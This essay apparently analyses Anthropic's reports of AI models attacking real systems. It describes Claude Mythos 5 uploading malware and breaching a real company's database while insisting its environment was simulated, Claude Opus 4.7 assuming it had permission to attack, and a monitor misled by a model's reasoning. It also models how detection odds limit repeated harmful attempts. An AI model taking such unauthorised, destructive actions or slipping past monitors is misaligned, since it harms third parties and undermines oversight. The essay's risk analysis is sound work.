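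In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository and eventually gained access to a real security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. After a long investigation, another model, which Anthropic used only internally, concluded that it was in a complete replica of the internet, an explanation few adults would find more plausible than a faulty internet setting.

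Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack, partly because the company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It rarely questioned this assumption.

In these cases, the errors of judgement helped cause the attacks, yet someone who had seen only the errors might have doubted that the models could carry out a long attack on a real system. The internal model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the incident. With better judgement and the same technical skill, these models would have been less dangerous.

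In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier conversation, they were much more likely to recognise it as coming from a real system. Mythos 5 could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but often didn't while pursuing its task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and also found recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

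Anthropic's experiments support this explanation. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, however, went ahead much less often when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

These incidents show that such failures can happen but not how often. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. It did not see the models try to hide their actions or pursue goals of their own, and it thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

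Skill and good judgement may also develop separately. The internal model was about as capable as Mythos 5 but showed more concern about real-world effects. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain much of the improvement, though it is unsure how well simulated results carry over to the real world.

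A forecaster should therefore judge whether a model has dangerous skills separately from how it might use them. A reckless mistake may be weak evidence about the first but strong evidence about the second. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that more frequent AI errors in AI research would increase the need for human oversight. Automated oversight can also miss errors. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

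In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's August assessment for leaving cyber risks out of its core threat models. The assessment does cover misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agree that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they think this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or training. An argument for low risk that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve, even if their judgement gets no worse.

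### Harms that unreliability does limit

Some people would object that this underestimates how much unreliability limits the harm a model can do. A model that makes frequent mistakes should struggle with any harm that requires a long series of correct actions with no person to fix its errors. Examples include running a whole research programme alone, surviving for months outside its developer's control, and sabotaging a company's work without ever leaving a noticeable trace.

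This is a good objection, and Anthropic uses a version of it. The misalignment argument in its *Risk Report* (2026) starts with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. A model's tendency to overlook its own errors would be relevant evidence, because a saboteur that doesn't notice its mistakes can't cover them up.

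How much protection unreliability provides depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose an AI agent has a 5% chance of succeeding at a harmful task. If it can try again without consequences, it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts. But if each failure has a probability d of alerting someone who stops the agent for good, then its chance of ever succeeding is

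P(success) = s / (s + (1 − s)d),

where s is the chance of success on each attempt. With s at 5% and d at 20%, the result is about 21%, however many times the agent is willing to try. Raising d to 50% lowers it to about 10%. Unreliability is therefore most protective when failures are easy to notice and someone is watching for them.

Unreliability offers much less protection when attempts take little effort, happen in private and are easy to check. An agent looking for weaknesses in a copy of a program can fail thousands of times without alerting anyone, and a test can show when it has found one. Unreliability also offers less protection when a skilled person supervises the model and discards its bad suggestions, because that person may need only one useful answer.

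A long task also doesn't always protect people from an unreliable model. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted many hours, and the models still broke into real systems after making serious errors about where they were or what they were allowed to do. Those errors didn't stop the technical work, and failing to notice that a target was real allowed an attack to continue. A different error, such as failing to notice that a command hadn't worked, might have ended it.

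For harms that require long independent action, the best evidence is how often a model completes tasks of similar length and difficulty without help, and whether it recovers from its mistakes. METR's judgement that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate projects lasting several weeks is evidence of this kind. It gives some reassurance about an AI running a research programme alone, but very little about one that helps a person for an afternoon.
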